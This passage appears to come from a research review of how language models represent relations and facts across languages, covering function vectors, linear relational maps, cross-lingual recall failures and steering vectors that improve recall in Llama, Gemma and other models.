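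The ten attention heads with the largest effects were also mostly the same across language pairs, with eight shared in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. The vector apparently encodes something like "give this word in another language" without specifying which language. This agrees with the finding that function vectors from French and Spanish prompts push towards foreign words in general.

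Rank is a weak measure, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, because a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still very unlikely to be the output. A vector that only made English words less likely would also improve the rank of every foreign word. The words that gained most were plausible equivalents of the source word, which is evidence against this explanation, but tracking unrelated foreign words would test it directly.

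Vectors for other tasks also transfer between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for detecting emotions improved results when reused in other languages with examples in the prompt, but couldn't fully replace the examples.

There is less evidence that languages share affine maps. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tested maps for plurals and colours in eight languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from long strings of suffixes. Xia and Kalita appear to have estimated each map from examples in the same language they tested it on. Their results suggest that a relation can be close to linear in several languages, but not that those languages share the same matrix.

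There seems to be no published test of whether a map estimated in one language works in another, but one would be easy to run. A researcher could estimate the matrix W and constant term b for "capital of" from English prompts, and W′ and b′ from French ones, and then apply all four combinations of matrix and constant term to French country names that were not used to estimate either map. If the two languages share the matrix and the constant term determines the output language, the English matrix should map "Pologne" to "Varsovie" with the French constant term and to "Warsaw" with the English one. The test should include only capitals whose names begin with different tokens in the two languages.

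### Facts that a model knows in only one language

A model may use the same mechanisms across languages and still answer differently depending on the language. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries and found that models often failed in one language to recall facts they could recall in another.

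In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage at which recall fails. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for facts from ten relations in six languages and used the logit lens to check whether the right English answer appeared in the middle layers.

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 21% |
| Wrong answer, although the right English word appeared midway | 17% |
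| Wrong answer, and the right English word never came first | 62% |

Most errors therefore seem to happen before the model picks the output language. But the last row must include facts that this small model doesn't know in any language, so restricting the test to facts it recalls in English would give a better estimate. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found that many failures occur later, when the model moves from a shared concept space to the output language, and that a linear shortcut around the final layers made answers more accurate and more consistent.

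Lu, Zhang and colleagues tried to repair both stages by adding vectors. For the late stage, they subtracted the average state in factual prompts from the average state in prompts that ask for a word in another language, and added the difference at layer 21. When the English answer was right midway through the model, this raised the share of correct final answers from 40% to 68%. For the earlier stage, they added the average state from prompts with five worked examples. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by up to 38 points in the weakest language, though putting five worked examples in the prompt still worked better.

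The vector for the earlier stage is an average over all the relations and languages, so it can't specify a particular relation such as "capital of" or "currency". Vectors made for each relation separately worked about as well. The vector therefore probably helps by strengthening fact recall in general rather than by clarifying which relation the prompt is about.

Even if two languages share a relation representation, a model can also fail to recall a fact across them because it doesn't connect the subject's name in the second language to the entity it learned about. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized invented facts and then learned from English prompts what the relations meant. It couldn't recall the facts in another language if the names of the people or things were different in that language.

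Languages with little training text have further disadvantages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within each language, models recall a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in the training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tokenizers built mainly for English create extra work for the early layers, which must reassemble words from fragments, and the late features that produce words in other languages are weak.

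Experiments on sharing also tend to exclude less common languages. EuroLLM completed 2,332 facts correctly in English but only 308 in Korean, 107 in Hebrew and 42 in Japanese, so Fierro and colleagues left out Hebrew and Japanese for that model. Word order may explain some of the gap, because the test needs sentences that end with the answer, which are unusual in Japanese. The evidence that "capital of" is the same operation across languages therefore comes mostly from languages in which the models already recall many facts.
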